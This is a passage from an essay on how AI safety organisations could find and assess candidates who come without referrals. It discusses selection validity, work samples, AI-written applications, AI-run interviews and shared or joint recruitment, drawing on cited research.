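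For an employer with 100 candidates, improving selection so that validity rises from 0.5 to 0.55 would help about as much as finding another 100 candidates. But if strangers are harder to judge and adding them lowers overall validity below about 0.46, doubling the pool would lead to a worse hire. An employer can reduce this risk by giving less weight to high scores that rest on weak evidence.

A gain of 0.12 standard deviations may still be worth the effort. If one standard deviation of performance were worth $100,000 a year to an employer, doubling the pool would be worth about $12,000 a year. That would easily pay for reading another 100 applications, though perhaps not for a full day of tests and interviews with every applicant. This estimate holds only if the new candidates are as good on average as the original ones.

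#### When rare skills make the gain larger

Doubling the pool matters more when very few people can do the job, because the smaller pool may contain no one the employer can hire. If one person in 200 has the right skills, a pool of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one such person, and a pool of 200 has a 63% chance.

AI safety employers often look for people with a rare combination of qualities. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses, spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers had trouble finding people who could lead work independently and also cared deeply about the risks from AI. If one professional in 20 has the first quality, one in ten has the second, and the two are unrelated, one in 200 has both.

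The gain is also larger if a few people are far more productive than everyone else, which may be true in research. If people who are twice as productive are four times as rare, the best person in a pool of 200 would be, on average, about 41% more productive than the best in a pool of 100. Nobody appears to have measured how much AI safety researchers differ in productivity, and an employer would still have to recognise the best candidate.

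### Judging applicants without a referral

Employers have several ways to judge a stranger, but these methods are less accurate than psychologists once thought. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed earlier research on how well hiring methods predict job performance. Researchers can usually measure the performance only of people an employer has hired, who may differ less from one another than applicants do. This makes a test look less useful than it is. Earlier reviews overcorrected for this because they applied adjustments from studies of applicants to studies of existing staff, where the problem is usually small.

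The table uses updated estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last two columns multiply each validity by the expected top score to give the average performance of the person an employer would choose.

| Method | Validity | Best of 100, standard deviations above average | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
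| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, the employer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers the same way. An employer that moves from unstructured to structured interviews gains about 0.58 standard deviations with the same 100 candidates. If it keeps the unstructured interview and doubles the pool, it gains less than 0.05. Combining methods works better still. Sackett and colleagues calculated an average validity of 0.47 for combinations of up to five common methods, including structured interviews and ability tests, which is close to the 0.5 assumed above.

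These averages come from many occupations, and results differ between employers. In about one setting in ten, the validity of a structured interview was 0.18 or less, no better than an average unstructured one. *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* (2023) notes that an interview can measure almost any skill or trait, so much depends on the questions. Asking every candidate the same questions about the AI safety community, for example, might not show whether they can run a payroll.

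Work samples, in which candidates do a small part of the job, are less valid on average than structured interviews, but their validity varies less. They could suit both hypothetical candidates. An employer could send the engineer a faulty testing tool to repair at home, and ask the manager to plan the budget and staffing of a fictional nonprofit that is about to double in size. If the assessors don't see names or CVs, they can't favour someone they know.

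A work sample has to match the job. One of the 25 interviewees described a test that measured different skills from those in the job description. Work samples are also less suitable for people who would learn the job after starting. An afternoon's exercise can't show whether someone will choose good research questions over several months, and a mentor's evaluation is better evidence of that.

Short paid projects let an employer observe someone's work for longer. A reader who replied to Marais suggested hiring outsiders to write a communications strategy, improve a recruitment process or review legal templates. The employer would get something useful, and the candidate would get a reference even if no job followed. The manager could do such a project in the evenings, and the engineer could do one from Nairobi as a contractor.

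Another reader went further and proposed hiring someone "reasonably good" for a three-month trial instead of spending three months on recruitment, comparing this to hiring a plumber, which people do without searching for the best one in the city. The comparison works better for bookkeeping than for research, where a poor hire can take up a supervisor's time for months. A trial would also be risky for the manager, who would have to give up a secure job for three months of guaranteed work.

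### The cost of reading applications, and AI's effect on them

Reading 670 applications for one post takes a recruiter about 56 hours at five minutes each. One of the 25 interviewees put the time at 30 seconds per CV. At that speed the reading takes less than six hours, but a recruiter can easily misjudge an unfamiliar career.

Applicants spend far more time on a hiring round than employers do. The interviewers gave an example in which 500 people each spend four hours on an application. That is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to fill one job. Advertising more widely increases the time applicants spend, even if it leads to a better hire.

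AI makes written applications less useful. One recruiter told the interviewers about applicants who could not discuss the experience on their CVs. Other recruiters had received CVs that matched the job description too precisely to be genuine.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies an AI tool for writing cover letters that Freelancer.com gave some of its users in April 2023. Before then, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters closely matched the job. Afterwards that correlation fell by 52%, and employers relied more on applicants' ratings from earlier work. The number of people hired did not change noticeably. In AI safety, a similar shift could make referrals even more important and leave newcomers worse off.

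Employers may hire weaker candidates even if the total number of hires stays the same. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same website to simulate a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than in the market before AI writing tools, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

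AI can also help employers judge some applicants more accurately. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments on hiring and start-up investment in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4–9% less accurate overall. But screening became more accurate for people from countries where English is not the main language, possibly because awkward English had been hiding their ability. The engineer might benefit less, because English is an official language in Kenya.

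#### Interviews run by AI

Employers can use AI to interview more people than their staff have time to meet. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that assigned 53,660 applications to interviews with either an AI system or a person. Human recruiters made the final decisions in both groups. The AI interviews led to more job offers than the human interviews, and more people started work and stayed for at least a short time.

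In the experiments in *Better Together* (2025), such an interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of those invited finished it. At that rate, an employer with 670 applicants would receive around 170 interview reports. Those who drop out may be less interested in the job, but they may also be strong candidates with little free time. An employer could lose fewer of them by letting applicants submit a work sample instead.

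### Shared lists and joint recruitment

Employers could save time by making better use of people they have already assessed. If a hiring round has 100 candidates and a selection validity of 0.5, the second-highest scorer will on average perform only 0.18 standard deviations below the top scorer. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* argued that when 300 to 500 people apply for each post, employers turn away many who are about as capable as the person they hire. Some of those rejected then get discouraged and find work in other fields.

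An employer that finds 20 promising candidates and hires one could ask the others whether it may recommend them elsewhere. The next employer would avoid much of the work of a first round. A shared list would let the engineer benefit from a good test result even if the employer that tested her couldn't sponsor her visa.

Such lists are less useful when employers want different things. Some AI safety organisations look first for commitment to the mission, while others care more about professional skill. A list should record which test a candidate took and how well they did, so each employer can decide whether the result is relevant. The list still won't include people who never heard about the first job.

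In joint recruitment, several employers advertise together and share an application form and a first test. One suggestion from the 25 interviews was to learn from the former Presidential Management Fellowship in the United States. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of general skills, such as writing and analysing a problem, and those who passed could apply to every federal agency for a paid two-year placement. AI safety organisations would find this harder to arrange, because they have no common employer to set the standard.

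A joint test could also cause every employer to miss the same excellent candidate. Suppose five employers each have a 40% chance of recognising an unusual but excellent candidate. If they judge independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If all five rely on one joint test with the same accuracy, the chance is 40%. Real employers make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. They could limit the risk by using the joint test only to remove clearly unsuitable applicants, then making their own choices from everyone who remains.

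Scouts can find strangers without asking for applications. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes Praxis, an event that introduced champion debaters to AI safety. The organisers researched the best debaters and invited them directly. The essay recommends more such events for mid-career people. This approach works best when success is public, as it is in debating. The Denver manager's achievements are mostly known to people at his company, so a scout would have to ask Denver technology firms who had managed their growth well.
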